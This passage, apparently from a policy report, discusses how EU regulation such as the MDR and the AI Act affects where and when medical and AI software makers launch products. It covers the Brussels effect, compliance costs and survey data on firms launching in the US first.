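The EU has about 450 million people, and few companies with a product that sells well can ignore it for long. According to MedTech Europe, more than 100 jurisdictions also accept a CE mark as full or partial grounds for market entry. That advantage may shrink, because Switzerland, Brazil, the UK and Australia have been reviewing how far to accept approvals from other places, such as the US. Australia already accepts evidence of foreign approval, and Rowe and colleagues found that 56 of the 71 AI devices listed in both Australia and the US were listed in the US first.

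A company can't avoid the rules by moving abroad either. Like the MDR, the AI Act applies wherever the maker is based, and it also covers foreign providers whose system's output is used in the EU. An American firm that scores job applicants for an employer in Paris has to comply, even if its staff and servers are in Texas, unless it turns the customer away.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford argues that EU rules often spread beyond the EU, an idea known as the Brussels effect. A company that must meet a strict standard in a large market may find it cheaper to meet that standard everywhere than to maintain two versions of its product. Siegmann and Anderljung applied the idea to the draft AI Act in 2022 and expected the effect to be particularly likely at large American technology companies with high-risk systems.

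Whether a company changes its product worldwide or only in the EU depends on how much it costs to keep two versions. Apple changed the iPhone's charging port worldwide to meet an EU rule because making two kinds of phone costs money. When the Digital Markets Act forced Apple to allow rival app stores, it at first allowed them only in the EU, because a software setting can differ by country at little cost. Companies used the same kind of setting for the delayed AI launches.

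Duties that govern how a company works are harder to confine to one market. A risk-management process, a set of bias tests or a quality system covers the whole product, and running a second, laxer process for American customers would save little. Medical device rules have already converged somewhat. In February 2026 the FDA based its quality rules on ISO 13485, the international standard that makers commonly use to meet the EU's requirements, so one quality system can now serve both markets. The strict standard is therefore more likely to spread through testing and paperwork than through visible features.

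### Place, timing or features

A higher risk class mainly affects when medical software launches in the EU. For a small maker, the wait for a certificate can be enough reason to launch in the US first. Makers stay out of the EU permanently only when European sales would never cover the cost of the certificate. In Svempe's survey, six of the 35 software makers had withdrawn, or were withdrawing, at least one product from the EU.

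A hiring or credit tool does not have to wait in a queue, so the decision to launch in the EU depends on whether European revenue covers the cost. A firm starting without a quality management system would need a margin of about €115,000 a year from the EU to cover the earlier estimate of €577,000 over five years. That is a small expense for a large company, and a small American one can delay it until it has customers at home. For general-purpose products, the cheapest option is to launch on time and exclude the listed uses in the EU, so the EU version differs only in its features.

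A European start-up has to pay for EU compliance before it wins its first local customer, while an American rival can earn money at home for several years before facing the same cost. Small European firms may therefore have the strongest reason to launch abroad first. But they also find selling overseas hardest, and in MedTech Europe's survey 58% of small device makers still put the EU first.
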